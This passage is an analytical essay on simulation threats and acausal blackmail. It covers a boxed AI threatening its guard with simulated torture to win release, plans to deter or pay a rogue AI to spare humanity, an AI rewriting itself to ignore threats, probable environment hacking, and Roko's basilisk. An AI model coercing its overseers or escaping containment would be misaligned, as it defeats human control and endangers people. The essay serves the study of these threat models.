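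A driver should swerve if a boulder rolls toward her car, because no one is using it to get something from her. But if people learn that drivers swerve for boulders, they can start rolling boulders to get what they want. A sophisticated threatener therefore has an incentive to look like a force of nature, for example by sending a simple program that can't negotiate or change course.

Either side can also make a mistake. An AI might begin the torture as blackmail because it wrongly predicts that Dave will yield. Or the AI might enjoy torture, and Dave might turn down its offer to stop because he mistakes the offer for blackmail. The torture then continues, although both would have preferred a deal.

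### Yielding some of the time

A person who never yields will sometimes suffer harm that yielding would have avoided, because threateners make mistakes and some threaten everybody. One proposal is to yield at random, just rarely enough that threateners don't gain from making threats.

The idea comes from Yudkowsky's treatment of the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Suppose you think an even split is fair and the proposer offers you only $4. If you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, the proposer expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5. She would have done better to offer an even split, and you still usually get the $4.

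Mikhail Samin applied this to threats. In his version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5, the one who swerves loses 1, and both lose 100 if they crash. A fair solution is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each driver on average. If your opponent commits to going straight, you can swerve 97% of the time. She then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than she would expect from the coin toss. You crash 3% of the time, rather than every time as you would if you never swerved.

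For Dave, let *G* be what the AI gains if he releases it, and *K* what it loses if it makes the threat and he refuses. If he yields with probability *y*, the AI expects *yG* − (1 − *y*)*K* from the threat and nothing from keeping quiet. The threat doesn't pay if

*y* < *K*/(*G* + *K*).

If the threat fails and the AI was bluffing, it loses nothing, so *K* is zero and Dave can't afford to yield at all. Yudkowsky's reset button changes this, because even a bluffer then has something to lose. How much the proposal helps Dave depends on how *K* compares with *G*. The last column of the table shows his expected loss when an AI threatens him anyway, with *H* a thousand times *C*:

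| AI's loss if Dave refuses (*K*) | Limit on *y* | Dave's expected loss near that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 1,000*C* |
| One hundredth of *G* | 1% | 990*C* |
| Equal to *G* | 50% | 500*C* |
| Twenty times *G* | 95% | 49*C* |

The proposal works well in Chicken because the threatener loses twenty times as much in a crash as she hopes to gain. An AI that badly wants to get out and risks only some computing power is more like the threatener in the second row. Dave would then yield less than once in a hundred times. This would hardly reduce his expected loss, and each time he yielded he would release a hostile AI. If he thinks releasing it is worse than the threatened torture, he should never yield, whatever *K* is.

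He would also need a source of chance that the AI can't predict. If it could foresee how his die would land, it would threaten him only when he was going to yield. Inside the box the AI controls the dice, so it could make any copy yield or refuse.

Samin's rule, like Yudkowsky's reasoning about fair splits, requires an estimate of what the other side stands to gain and lose. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about those stakes not to give in, and Dave knows very little about what this AI wants.

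## Counter-simulations, and simulation threats aimed at an AI

Copies can protect Dr. Evil as well as threaten him. Elga concluded that he should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this, because Dr. Evil could have defended himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation beforehand, each in a state of mind matching his own, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. On reading the letter, he should then be confident that he is one of those brains, so he should not surrender.

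Dr. Evil's enemies could in turn make thousands of brains and torture the ones that refused to surrender, and he could respond by making millions. Elga didn't like to think that the fate of the Earth might depend on this "brain race".

Suppose there are *N* hostile copies, whom the enemy will torture if they refuse, and *M* protective copies, whom Dr. Evil's machines will torture if they yield. By indifference, he is equally likely to be any of the *N* + *M* + 1 people reading the letter. Refusing costs him *T* if he is a hostile copy. Yielding costs him *T* if he is a protective copy and *C* if he is the original. His expected losses are therefore

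refusing: *NT* / (*N* + *M* + 1), and yielding: (*MT* + *C*) / (*N* + *M* + 1),

so under CDT he should yield only if

*NT* > *MT* + *C*.

Only the difference between *N* and *M* matters. If giving up his plans would be half as bad for Dr. Evil as torture, one duplicate is enough to make him surrender. Adding one protective brain makes him hold out, and adding a second duplicate makes him surrender again. The same applies to Dave. If releasing the AI is a hundred times as bad as being tortured, and the AI is running a million copies of him, his employer needs at least 999,900 protective copies to keep him from releasing it.

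A referee objected that Dr. Evil believes the brains exist only because he remembers making them, and that if he trusts this memory, he should also trust that he is the man who made them. Elga answered, as he had about the duplicate, that Dr. Evil can trust the memory without being sure it is his own.

The defense has the same practical weakness as the threat. Once Dr. Evil has surrendered, torturing the brains does him no good, so he needs a machine that will torture them anyway. The defense is also nasty, although the protective brains are not harmed as long as everyone who thinks like Dr. Evil refuses to surrender.

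A milder proposal from LessWrong is to promise rewards. People who hope to one day control powerful computers could promise to simulate anyone who receives a threat like Dave's, and to give every copy who refuses a blissful life. If *M* is now the number of these copies and *B* is the value of the bliss to each, Dave should yield only if *NT* > *MB* + *C*. This requires no torture, but suffering may outweigh bliss. If a thousand years of torture is a thousand times as bad as the promised life is good, the people making the promise would need roughly a thousand copies for each of the AI's. If no amount of bliss could make up for the torture, no number of copies would be enough. Dave also has to believe that people will keep the promise long after the danger has passed.

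### Deterring a rogue AI

In 2007, Nelson proposed aiming such a promise at the AI. Suppose that people lose control of an AI in some possible futures and build a safe one in others. Nelson wanted people to promise that, if they build a safe AI, they will simulate the rogue AIs they might have built and penalize those that misbehave. A rogue AI that knew of the promise would have to wonder whether it was in one of these simulations.

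The AI is then in Dave's position. The penalty replaces torture in Dave's causal calculation, and what the AI would gain by harming people in the real world replaces *C*.

Nelson saw this as a possible last line of defense, likely to fail but worth trying given the stakes. He also doubted that people would give in to the same pressure. In *Adam Elga on deterrence*, he guessed that Elga himself would not actually surrender in Dr. Evil's place, but admitted that nobody could test the guess.

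Earlier in the same month, he had listed six ways the plan could go wrong:

1. The AI might destroy the world before it gets around to considering that it may be in a simulation. (Nelson allowed that it might later change its mind and make a new world for people to live in.)
2. It might reason badly and dismiss the possibility.
3. Its programmers, sure that their own world is real, might build in the assumption that the AI's world is real too.
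4. If the AI came about by an evolutionary process, acting as though it is not in a simulation might have been useful enough to become a fixed assumption.
5. An AI that follows something like EDT might decide to create many simulated copies of itself.
6. Its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation, or might include a rule against letting anyone manipulate it with rewards or punishments.

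Nelson considered the AI irrational in the first four cases, in the sense that AIs in its situation would do better on average if they accepted that they might be in a simulation. He didn't say this of the last two. An AI that wants only real paperclips has no reason to care about simulated ones, so a penalty can deter it only by affecting something it values outside the simulation.

### An AI that cannot understand threats

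One objection on LessWrong was that a rogue AI would protect itself before anyone could threaten it. It could rewrite itself so that it couldn't understand such threats, and do this before it first looked at the outside world. Anyone who later simulated it would find the change already made, and punishing it would be pointless because it could never have responded to the threat.

This is the race to commit first, and the AI moves first inside its opponents' own simulation. The reply was that the people running the simulation might punish the AI anyway. An AI that foresaw this would have to decide whether blinding itself was worth the risk.

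The reply put this as a calculation. Let *P*<sub>b</sub> be the AI's chance of achieving its goal in the real world if it behaves badly and turns the Earth into computing hardware, and *P*<sub>g</sub> its chance if it leaves the Earth alone. Let *P*<sub>n</sub> be its credence that it is not in a simulation. If it blinds itself, it will go on to convert the Earth, which succeeds with probability *P*<sub>b</sub> in the real world and always fails in a simulation. If it keeps its understanding, it leaves the Earth alone and succeeds with probability *P*<sub>g</sub> either way. It should therefore blind itself only if

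*P*<sub>b</sub> × *P*<sub>n</sub> > *P*<sub>g</sub>.

Suppose converting the Earth would give it a 99% chance of success and leaving the Earth alone a 90% chance. An AI that is 95% sure it is in the real world should blind itself, since 0.99 × 0.95 is about 0.94. An AI that is only 80% sure should not, since 0.99 × 0.80 is about 0.79. The result depends heavily on how much the AI gives up by being good:

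| Chance of success if it leaves the Earth alone (*P*<sub>g</sub>) | Credence in being simulated needed to deter it, with *P*<sub>b</sub> = 99% |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 10% | 90% |

So the threat works best on an AI that is already powerful enough that people can hardly interfere with it. An AI that expects people to switch it off unless it acts quickly has much more to lose by sparing them.

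The calculation also assumes that the simulators would punish an AI that could never have understood them. They would do so after winning, when there was nothing left to deter, so their threat is hard to believe for the same reason as the one made by Armstrong's AI. The calculation further assumes that they would let a well-behaved AI pursue its goal, and that the AI would count success inside a simulation as success. If its goal is in the real world, both probabilities are irrelevant whenever it is in a simulation.

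Nelson's critics on LessWrong also assumed that a deterrent simulation is a threat. Someone pointed out that the plan is sure to fail only if every such simulation counts as a threat and every AI makes itself ignore all threats.

### When the AI mistakes who is giving it orders

An AI that takes simulations seriously may also be dangerous to its makers. Yudkowsky, in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, describes how a distant superintelligence might take advantage of it. (He credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with noticing the problem and Nelson with a less general version.)

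Suppose engineers build an AI to do what its programmers really want. It receives keystrokes, works out who caused them, and tries to serve that person's wishes. A distant superintelligence runs a great many AIs that this one can't tell apart from itself. The AI concludes that it is probably one of them, and that the superintelligence is therefore probably causing the keystrokes. It could then end up serving the superintelligence even though the engineers are the ones typing.

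Nobody has threatened the AI here. The superintelligence has changed what the AI believes about its surroundings, and the AI's ordinary goals do the rest. Yudkowsky calls this "probable environment hacking" and expects it to happen by default under three conditions:

- The AI reasons about the causes of what it senses while treating itself as part of the world, so that it can consider being in a simulation.
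- It thinks that distant superintelligences probably follow decision theories like FDT and care what happens in our part of the universe.
- Its goals are of a kind that someone can redirect by changing its beliefs about its environment.

The second condition matters because the superintelligence can't reach the AI directly, so the threat has to work through the AI's own model of the superintelligence. A superintelligence that follows a decision theory like FDT may treat its decision to run the simulations as determining what distant AIs will predict about it, and an AI that understands this will predict the simulations. The superintelligence would prefer that the AI expect the simulations without its having to run them, which is the same reason Armstrong's AI has for bluffing.

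Yudkowsky recommends that designers try to keep AIs with limited jobs from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. He also suggests a check that depends on a direct signal, such as a switch that people can press, because an AI's false belief about its environment can't change whether the switch has been pressed.

Yudkowsky's advice conflicts with Nelson's plan. The plan can deter a rogue AI only if the AI thinks about who might be simulating it, but an AI that does so is vulnerable to control by whoever can run the most simulations. A designer who followed Yudkowsky's advice would give up Nelson's last line of defense but would be less likely to need it.

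### Paying an AI to spare humanity

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) replaced Nelson's penalty with a reward. He proposes that people who have built a safe superintelligence simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. When a rogue AI takes over a simulated society, the simulators watch what it does. The AI passes if it prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, otherwise leaves people alone, and rewrites itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it is clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation.

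An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe. One that fails gets none, but the simulators don't torture it and may give it a server to run on. Matolcsi would give fewer planets to an AI that killed people while taking over, and would still give two to one that left only some people alive and free.

An AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible would lose one planet's worth by sparing humanity if it is in the real world, but gain ten planets' worth if it is in one of Matolcsi's simulations. So it should spare humanity if 10*p* > 1 − *p*, where *p* is its credence that it is in such a simulation. This holds when *p* is above one in eleven, or about 9%.

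Matolcsi chose rewards partly because an AI might refuse to give in to threats. But for an AI that mainly wants to survive, he proposes making its chance of survival depend on what it does: 100% if it hands the world over to an AI that shares human values, 50% if it merely spares humanity, and at most 25% if it harms people unnecessarily.

Nate Soares, who had earlier argued that decision theory would not save humanity from a rogue AI, thought that an AI concerned with its own experiences should regard such an offer as a threat and ignore it. The disagreement is over what to compare the offer with. A simulated AI gains even from a 25% chance of survival compared with never existing, but a rogue AI has to fear a shutdown it would never have faced if nobody ran these simulations. One test is whether the AI would have been better off if nobody had approached it. By that test, the paperclip maximizer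 is getting an offer, while the AI that wants to survive may be getting a threat.

#### Whether the number of simulations matters

Let *a* be the chance that a civilization like ours succeeds in building a safe superintelligence, *S* the number of simulations it then runs, and *R* the number of planets it pays in each. A paperclip maximizer choosing a policy in advance expects to gain *aSR* planets from sparing humanity and to lose 1 − *a*. It should spare humanity if

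*aSR* > 1 − *a*.

*S* and *R* appear only as a product, so a million simulations that give the AI ten planets each are worth exactly as much to it as one that gives it ten million. Soares therefore thought that the simulations contributed nothing and that "bamboozle" was the wrong word. If the plan works at all, it works because civilizations that succeed give up resources on behalf of the ones that fail. Matolcsi agreed that this is true of an ideal maximizer. He still wanted many simulations, because the first AI to take over may reason less ideally and be more swayed by the odds that it is in a simulation.

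The calculation is an example of *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can't communicate each do something for the other because each can predict that the other will. (A follower of CDT who uses SIA gets the same inequality.) The calculation also shows that people who win give up planets they could have filled with happy lives, and Matolcsi concedes that someone who only wants as much happiness as possible should think the trade is a bad deal.

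### Who would keep the promise

The AI has to believe that somebody will keep Matolcsi's promise. Wei Dai argued that no commitment made today would bind people once they have built a superintelligence. He compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever becomes rich, which the adult will ignore.

Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures, and that he was asking for no more than this. Wei Dai objected that a rich man hardly notices a small loss because he has already bought most of what he wants, but people who value every additional planet equally will notice each one they give up.

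Matolcsi wanted to bind himself because he expected his feelings to change. He is now afraid that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a few planets seems trivial. A million years after a happy outcome, he might find the trade absurd. But the AI can predict this change as well as he can, which gives it a reason to doubt him.

The deal can still work if the AI doubts that people will deliver the reward. One participant suggested that an AI that couldn't tell whether they would might put the chance at one half. That halves the expected reward, but the simulators can make up for it by offering twice as much, provided that the AI also finds the larger offer credible.

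Another participant, Buck, advised against committing to the plan itself because he thought acausal trade could be very dangerous. He thought people should commit only to thinking the argument through carefully once they have a superintelligence, and to carrying out the plan if it still seems good. Someone who has committed to honoring such bargains may be easier to blackmail. Matolcsi accepted this, and said in a later comment that nobody should directly promise to carry out the plan until people understand how to handle this kind of blackmail.

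### Which worlds could pay, and for which AI

Soares's main objection was that too few civilizations would be able to provide compensation. He assumed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe constantly splits into branches that are all real. Someone who thinks humanity has a 20% chance of success need not think that it succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from today. Success or failure may already be almost settled, and the 20% may only reflect that person's uncertainty about which it will be.

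Suppose that humanity will fail unless 75 quantum events in a row, each with even odds, go its way. It then succeeds in only 1/2<sup>75</sup> of branches, or about one in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>. According to Soares, the survivors could hardly buy a single star for the humans in the failed branches, even if they offered everything they had.

Matolcsi answered that the branches need not have split today. Any civilization similar enough to ours could give up resources to rescue us, including one that split off 200 years ago. Soares accepted that a split fifty years ago would help a great deal, because small quantum differences would have caused different people to be born. But the survivors would then be strangers, with many other doomed populations to rescue. People in a branch that split off more recently would care more about us in particular, but they are less likely to be alive.

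The AI may also have to give up more than a planet to spare humanity. The fastest way to colonize the universe might be to use the whole Earth as a factory, so leaving people alive could delay the AI. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year's delay makes about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently unreachable. Allowing for aliens who may be expanding toward us, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million.

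If *x* is the share of the AI's universe that it loses by sparing humanity, successful civilizations have to pay more than *x*(1 − *a*)/*a* of theirs. The table compares a loss of one star, if a universe contains 2<sup>75</sup> of them, with a year's delay at Matolcsi's upper figure:

| Chance of success (*a*) | Payment if mercy costs one star | Payment if mercy costs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | One star | One part in 100 million |
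| 1% | 99 stars | One part in a million |
| One in a million | A million stars | One hundredth |
| One in 100 million | 100 million stars | Everything |
| 1/2<sup>75</sup> | Everything | More than everything |

If the odds are anywhere near even, people would need to give up only a tiny share. Matolcsi thinks they would easily agree to give up one part in ten million, which would compensate for a year's delay if *a* were above about 9%. If he is wrong about the odds by many orders of magnitude, no offer will be large enough.

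#### Guessing what the AI wants

The survivors also have to know which AI to compensate. Their own AI was safe, so they never met the one that killed everybody elsewhere, which might have wanted paperclips, giant gold obelisks or anything else. One participant supposed that specifying a rogue AI takes 100 bits of information. There would then be about 10<sup>30</sup> kinds, too many for the survivors to set aside ten planets for each.

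Matolcsi's solution is for each successful civilization to choose at random which kind of AI to simulate. If a particular AI arises in one out of 10<sup>30</sup> failed worlds, and successful worlds simulate it equally rarely, its expected gain and loss shrink by the same factor, so the comparison between them doesn't change. The method works only if successful civilizations simulate each kind of AI about as often as it arises in failed worlds, or if the AIs can't tell whether they do.

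Soares at first thought that the survivors would waste nearly all their resources on plausible AIs that never existed. He and Matolcsi prepared to bet on this before a panel of judges, but while they were settling the terms, Matolcsi persuaded him that he was wrong, and Soares publicly withdrew the objection. He later agreed with another critic that it may be hard to fool a superintelligence about whether it is in a simulation, and that the survivors could get much less for their resources if they failed.

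Soares also had a simpler account of what might happen. If civilizations are willing to pay to save other species, they don't need a simulation to do it. They could travel until they met a rogue AI and offer it a star for a stored copy of its creators. But anyone could make such an offer, including aliens who wanted human minds for their own purposes. He thought a purchase by such aliens was more likely than rescue, and death was more likely than either.

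### Rival simulators

Lucius Bushnaq, another critic, observed that the AI can run simulations too. Suppose humanity has one chance in a thousand of winning and would then run a million simulations, for an average of a thousand. If the AI wins, it can run 100,000 simulations of its own early life in which nobody punishes it for killing people. A young AI that knew this would be only about 1% confident that it was in a simulation run by humans, compared with 99.9% if the AI ran no simulations.

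This is Elga's brain race again, and the AI has the advantage because it is much more likely to end up controlling a universe's resources. Bushnaq doubted the race would happen because he expected both sides to settle for shares that reflected their chances of winning.

How much the AI gains from its simulations depends on what it wants. They make no difference to a paperclip maximizer, because nothing it does inside them affects the number of real paperclips. It still has to compare losing one planet in the real world with gaining ten in a human simulation, and its own simulations don't change the relative odds of those two outcomes. It could promise its simulated selves planets for killing people, but it would have to give them planets it already meant to turn into paperclips.

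By contrast, if an AI wants to survive and can expect its older self to give every simulated copy a long life, harming humanity exposes it to a 1% risk of being in a human simulation instead of 99.9%. This strategy is the fifth danger on Nelson's list. Matolcsi mentions it but says he doesn't know how to reason about it.

Simulators might also have purposes unrelated to either side. One participant in a LessWrong discussion suggested that they might be testing whether an AI would kill its creators, looking for the best way to capture a star's energy, or developing characters for a video game. An AI can't observe the world outside, so it can't assume that its simulators want humanity to live. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is its credence that they will reward it for sparing humanity and *p*<sub>2</sub> is its credence that they will give it the same reward for not sparing humanity, then it should spare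 humanity only if (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>) times the reward is greater than what it would lose by doing so.

The other side replied that hardly anyone would run a simulation to reward extermination. In most of the alternatives, people would die only as a by-product, and the AI could avoid that by giving up very little, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. This is a fair point about motives, but such a small sacrifice also makes the decision depend on a very slight difference between *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and the AI has very little to go on in estimating either.

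### Whether an AI would take any of this seriously

Matolcsi admits that a rogue AI might dismiss an offer of planets it can't see from simulators it can't see. A critic who posts as Ape in the coat thinks that people are confused about self-locating belief, and that these plans rely on a superintelligence being confused in exactly the same way.

Current AI models sometimes recognize tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. The models were from an earlier generation, and the tasks looked artificial, so a model could spot them from clues in the text. The result doesn't show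 that a model would suspect its whole world of being a simulation without such clues, or that the suspicion would make it behave better. Nelson and Matolcsi need an AI that can never be confident that it isn't being tested, but a model that behaves well only when it notices a test may behave worse when it is confident that there isn't one.

The debate has continued mainly within discussions of what an AI takeover would be like. A May 2025 LessWrong post considered whether civilizations should randomize to make it less likely that they all fail in the same way, if one survivor can rescue others. Posts from February 2026 that link to Matolcsi's consider whether reward-seeking AIs would respond to distant incentives, and whether good treatment could make AIs less inclined to take over. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) also cites him. In *Knight Lee's Shortform*, Lee mentions that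 citation while discussing the popular view that a rogue AI would be just kind enough not to kill everyone. He worries that people who believe a takeover is survivable may put less effort into preventing one. Matolcsi never offered his plan as a substitute for prevention. He expects that an AI in a hurry to seize power might kill a great many people first, because losing a few planets would matter little to it compared with a better chance of winning the universe.

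## Threats from agents who never send a message

An *acausal threat* reaches its target only through the target's reasoning about the threatener. The target imagines an agent that would punish people who didn't help it, decides that such an agent may exist one day, and helps it for fear of punishment. The agent benefits from this help, which may come long before anyone builds it.

*Roko's basilisk*, LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on the best-known case, explains the mechanism with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob doesn't exist yet, but Alice has his complete program and is certain that someone will run it. She can see from the program that Bob will do things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't, so she has a reason to leave the money.

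The threat has four links:

1. Alice models Bob well enough to know what he will do.
2. Bob models Alice well enough to know how she chose and what moved her.
3. Alice's choice depends on her model. She pays if the Bob in it would punish her, and otherwise keeps her money.
4. Bob punishes her if she didn't pay, although by then it is too late to get the money.

Alice can ignore a Bob who follows CDT, because she can see in his program that he would treat her choice as settled and not punish her. A Bob who follows FDT, or the timeless decision theory from which Yudkowsky developed it, may reason differently. Alice has in effect run his program in her head, so his decision now is also the one she predicted. From his point of view, she pays him because he is an agent that punishes.

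### Roko's basilisk

On July 23, 2010, a LessWrong contributor known as Roko described a threat of this kind in a post about the burdens of altruists. The forum deleted the post, but its encyclopedia entry quotes the main passage. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a longer article on a wiki hostile to LessWrong, quotes it too.

The punisher in Roko's argument was the AI that Yudkowsky's circle hoped to build. Its goal would be humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky's term for what people want, worked out in a way that leaves room for moral progress. Roko suggested that this AI might have committed itself to punishing people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but had given less than all their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would make such people give more and so make a good outcome more likely. People who had never thought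 about the problem would be safe, while those who had thought about this argument would be in the most danger because they could better simulate the AI.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI on the CEV plan, and he wanted a design that couldn't punish people who were trying to help. Many retellings turn his argument into an appeal for donations. He also proposed a cheap way out, based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Anyone who buys a lottery ticket and firmly intends to donate the winnings will win in some branch, and Roko thought this would satisfy the AI. He answered "sure" when someone asked whether he was really doing this.

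Yudkowsky replied with an angry comment. He called Roko an idiot and told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, since only that could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out the threat. Within four hours, according to RationalWiki, he had deleted the post and the discussion under it. He then banned the topic, and the ban lasted until October 2015. (The name came later. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and reading Roko's argument was supposedly just as dangerous.)

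The ban convinced many outsiders that LessWrong's members believed the argument. LessWrong's entry says they generally rejected it from the start, and RationalWiki, which is critical of the forum, agrees that the deleted comments contained extensive refutations. Deleting those comments left worried readers with fewer counterarguments.

Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about a CEV-based AI. He said he was shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, had immediately published it. He also feared that some variant might survive the obvious objections, and he saw no benefit to readers that could justify the risk. His 2010 comment largely supports this account. In it, he warned that Roko might have given superintelligences a stronger motive for blackmail, but he also doubted that anyone foolish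 enough to think about them that way knew enough to be in danger.

There is some evidence, though thin, that the idea distressed readers. Roko reported that one person at the Singularity Institute, the organization behind LessWrong, had terrible nightmares about it, but he didn't name the person. In his deletion notice, Yudkowsky wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" but gave no details. Roko later wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. RationalWiki's editors say that frightened LessWrong readers emailed them for help.

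The only figures come from a 2016 survey of LessWrong's scattered readership, which asked whether people had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. According to RationalWiki, 142 people (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be representative, and "any sort of anxiety" could mean a moment of unease or a week of distress. So some readers were upset, but nobody has shown that many were, or that the community as a whole took the threat seriously.

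### Whether a human can model the agent

The first link is the weakest, and some simple algebra shows why. Let *h*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that the target helps if he imagines an agent that punishes, and *h*<sub>0</sub> the chance that he helps otherwise. Let *m*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that he imagines a punishing agent if the real one *will* punish, and *m*<sub>0</sub> the chance that he imagines one if it *won't*. His help is worth *V* to the agent, punishing him costs it *K*, and *u* is the chance that he doesn't help. A policy of punishing then pays only if

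(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) × (*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>0</sub>) × *V* > *u* × *K*.

Someone who has read Roko's post imagines a punishing AI because Roko described one. He would imagine the same AI whatever the real one would do, so *m*<sub>1</sub> equals *m*<sub>0</sub> and the left side is zero. He may give away everything he owns out of terror, but the AI benefits from that whether or not it ever punishes anybody. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2014 when he wrote that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to expose themselves to this kind of blackmail even on purpose.

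A defender can answer that Alice doesn't need Bob's whole program. People predict what banks will do without simulating them, and someone might work out from general principles that AIs of a certain type punish. The dependence would then be slight but real. Suppose *m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub> is one in a million, the threat raises the chance of help by ten percentage points, and nine targets in ten still don't help. Punishing then has a net benefit if the value of the help is more than nine million times the loss from carrying out a punishment.

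A superintelligence that didn't mind causing pain might find that worthwhile, but Roko's AI is benevolent, so it has to count the victim's suffering as part of *K*. About 150,000 people die every day, so a donor who brought the AI into existence one second sooner would save one or two lives. If each person saved gained forty years, the punishment could be no worse than losing about four minutes of ordinary life, which is far milder than torture. The objection therefore defeats Roko's argument as it applies to people today, though it doesn't rule out such threats between two AIs that can read each other's programs.

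### Whether the agent can model the target

Bob also has to know about Alice. If she died long before anyone ran his program, he would have to reconstruct her, and RationalWiki objects that most of the information needed to do so would be permanently lost.

This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because the AI might arrive within the target's lifetime. It could then punish the actual person rather than a copy, and look up his donations in his bank records. But it couldn't learn from those records what he would have done if he had expected no punishment. A man who gave nothing may be someone no threat could have persuaded, and the AI gains nothing by punishing people like him.

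### Punishing people for the past

Most of the commenters who rejected Roko's argument in 2010 based their objection on the fourth link. They argued that once the AI exists, torturing people for what they failed to do uses resources and can't make the AI exist any sooner.

This fully answers a threatener that follows CDT. A defender can reply that an AI following FDT would punish anyway if its decision and the target's prediction were the same computation. But this works only if the target's picture of the AI depends on what the AI decides. If it doesn't, FDT also recommends saving the resources. Even where there is some dependence, the AI would prefer to be feared without following through, as with any bluff. Yudkowsky allows that two AIs might learn enough about each other to rule out bluffing, but he asks why a target would make that effort when it would give its blackmailer a reason to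 follow through.

Roko's choice of punisher makes the fourth link even weaker, because an AI with humane values would presumably object to torture. Yudkowsky put the chance of a friendly AI doing this at about zero, and said that if he expected a design to do it, he would build a different AI. A defender could assume a less kind punisher, but then people would be threatened into helping create an AI that tortures people, and a frightened person might sensibly try to prevent it instead. That is more or less how Roko reacted. In the formula, *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>0</sub> is negative for anyone who responds this way, and the AI would do better not to threaten them.

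### Ignoring the threat

If the target behaves the same whatever he imagines, *h*<sub>1</sub> equals *h*<sub>0</sub> and the AI again has no reason to punish him. Yudkowsky recommended this policy in a 2010 comment. It is the same as Dave's policy of refusing, but it should be easier to follow here because the target has no messages to ignore.

A defender might object that the AI could apply one rule to everybody who had heard the argument. If one reader in ten gives in, the AI may still gain from the rule, and the nine who ignored the threat suffer with no benefit to anyone. RationalWiki replies that if the AI can't predict that you would ignore it, its model of you isn't good enough to make a copy that is really you, so it can't punish you by punishing the copy. This doesn't protect someone who is still alive when the AI arrives, whom it could punish directly. Ignoring the threat therefore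 defeats it only where the AI can tell who would have ignored it. Otherwise, the more people ignore the threat, the less the AI gains from the rule.

The policy also lacks a proof. According to LessWrong's entry, nobody has formally shown that theories like FDT give in to blackmail, or worked out a general account of how agents avoid it.

### Agents that would punish the opposite

A participant in the 2014 MetaFilter thread *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* pointed out that whatever a person did, some future AI might resent it. One AI might wish it didn't exist and punish those who had helped to create it. Another might care only about results and punish everyone who tried and failed. The participant advised ignoring all these possible punishers and acting for normal reasons.

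Critics of Pascal's wager make the same objection. Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to live as a believer because the possible reward is infinite, and his critics answer that there might be a god who punishes people for believing out of prudence. Yudkowsky raised the possibility of an opposing AI in the original discussion. The anthropologist Beth Singler's article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* takes its title from the parallel with Pascal, and RationalWiki reports that in 2020 Roko accepted the comparison.

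Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the target's credence that an AI will punish him for not helping, *p*<sub>2</sub> his credence that one will punish him for helping, *T* the loss from the punishment and *c* the cost of helping. He should help only if

(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>) × *T* > *c*.

Roko once estimated the risk he had run at about one in 500. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is 1/500 and *p*<sub>2</sub> is 1/501, the difference is about four in a million. If *p*<sub>2</sub> is 1/499, the target should avoid helping even if helping would require no sacrifice.

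The defender can fairly answer that the two credences needn't be close. Almost any agent with goals would like to exist sooner, so AIs that punish their own creators should be rare. But the donors Roko had in mind were paying to make AI *safe*. An unsafe AI would have gained if they had kept their money, so it has as much reason to threaten donors as a safe AI has to threaten people who don't donate. People who donate to prevent unsafe AI usually think it is rather likely, so by their own estimates the AI that punishes donors could be the more probable of the two. The objection doesn't show that the threats cancel exactly, but it leaves the target unable to tell which outweighs the other.

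An agent who never sends a message can't strengthen its threat by making the punishment worse, because without a message, everything the target might do carries some tiny chance of disaster. A worse punishment does help the stranger in Pascal's mugging, who is present and states his demand.

### How Dave's position differs

Dave has received a message, which is evidence that somebody wants something from him. If the AI is honest, what the message says depends on what the AI will do. Roko's readers can only imagine a threat, and what they imagine doesn't depend on what any future AI decides.

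Dave also knows who is threatening him. The AI is in the room, and he can ask who designed it, how much hardware it has and whether it has lied before, whereas Roko's readers have to pick one AI from all those that someone might build. Dave also knows that the AI wants him to let it out. Roko first thought his AI would demand all of a person's disposable income, then suggested that it would settle for a lottery ticket. One participant in the MetaFilter discussion joked that he couldn't work out which organization to send his money to, since LessWrong didn't endorse the basilisk.

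These differences make the threat against Dave much stronger than the one against Roko's readers, but they also give him defenses that those readers lack. He can switch the AI off, and the AI couldn't threaten a guard who never looked at the screen. Nobody can switch off an AI that doesn't exist yet, and once a person has thought of an acausal threat, it is too late to avoid receiving it.

### Two uses of simulation

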